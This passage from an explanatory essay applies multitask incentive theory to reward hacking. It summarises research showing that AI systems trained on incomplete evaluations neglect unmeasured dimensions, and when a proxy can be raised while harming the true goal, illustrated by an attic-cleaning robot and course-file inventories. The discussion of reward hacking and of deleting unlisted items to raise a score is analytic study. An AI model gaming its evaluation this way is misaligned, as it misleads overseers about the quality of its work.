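B₁ is the value of an extra hour on the measured task, B₂ is the value of an hour on the unmeasured one, and d is the number of hours of unmeasured work that the extra hour displaces. Suppose an hour spent raising a course score is worth 10, an hour spent checking that the readings make sense is worth 20, and each hour on the score displaces half an hour of checking. The best reward is 10 − 20 × 0.5 = 0. If work on the score made checking easier, d would be negative and the best reward would be higher than 10.

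The contractor result depends on strong assumptions. The two tasks must compete for the same attention, the unmeasured one must be essential, and pay must rise or fall in proportion to the measure. The worker must also be willing to do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. If a department repaired no files until it had a target, it might stop repairing them once the target was removed, and blind students would be no better off.

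Holmstrom and Milgrom offer two other ideas that suit such a department. One is to give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. A repair team could then have a target while someone else decides which files to retire. The other is to restrict what people may do when their work is hard to measure. For example, teachers could be required to get approval before deleting a listed file. Both approaches take time, and the first fails if both people report to a manager who wants a high score.

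Pay at fast-food chains fits the theory. Franchisees, who gain if their restaurant's long-term value rises, kept at least 90% of their sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no bonus tied to sales or profit. This evidence shows how firms arranged pay, but it doesn't test whether removing rewards reduces deletion.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the theory to AI systems. They assume that the quality of an answer has more dimensions than the evaluation covers, that the system has limited resources, and that training makes the system respond to the evaluation. They prove that the system will generally put less effort into the unmeasured dimensions than its designer wants. They also argue that coverage gets worse as agents gain tools, because each pair of tools can interact. If every pair matters, 10 tools create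 55 things to check, counting both tools and pairs, and 20 tools create 210.

Wang and Huang's model supports the claim that some neglect remains while the evaluation is incomplete and influences the system. How much remains depends on what the evaluation leaves out and how strongly it influences the system. Their conclusion goes further than the model supports, saying that reward hacking is a structural result and not a bug that developers can correct. Adding missing content to the evaluation can still prevent a particular deletion from raising the score.

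### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when it is impossible to raise a proxy while harming the goal. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies, meaning two ways of behaving, that the proxy and the goal rank in opposite orders:

Proxy(B) > Proxy(A) and Goal(B) < Goal(A)

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms can raise the proxy and lower the true value, because cleaning one more counted room adds at least as much true value as neglecting the kitchen removes. If the proxy counts only the attic, the robot can raise the proxy and lower the true value by cleaning the attic instead of the other two rooms.

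The same reasoning shows how complete an inventory has to be. If a course has 100 equally valuable files, each either usable or missing, and the inventory omits one, the score can't rise while the total value falls. If the inventory omits two, a teacher can repair one listed file, delete both unlisted ones and get a higher score for a less useful course. In general, the omitted items together must be worth no more than the least valuable listed item.

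Partial scores remove even that small allowance. If the inventory omits one file, the teacher can delete that file and raise a listed one from 80 to 90. The score then rises, even though the course has lost a whole file and improved another by only 10 points.

Skalse and colleagues prove a broader version of this for systems with finitely many situations and actions, where rewards depend only on the current situation and action. If the system can vary the probabilities of its actions freely, a proxy that distinguishes between policies at all is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the goal does. If the system has only a finite set of policies, there is always a useful unhackable proxy that is simpler or finer than the goal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that this second result needs one more condition, which excludes cases where the policies differ in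 only one direction, but describes the omission as minor.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that this definition of an unhackable proxy is "clearly too restrictive". Skalse and colleagues largely accept the point. Under their definition, a single pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if no search would ever find that pair. They note that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked, and their result does not measure how much harm the hacking would do.

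The deletion property is achievable because it requires much less. It covers only the removal of needed items, so a score that has it can still reward blank files or the neglect of unlisted ones. Skalse and colleagues suggest preventing hacking by limiting either the available policies or how hard the system optimizes the proxy. Requiring approval before anyone deletes a listed file limits the available policies. Stopping work on a score once it reaches a reasonable level, and spending the remaining time on user tasks, limits optimization.
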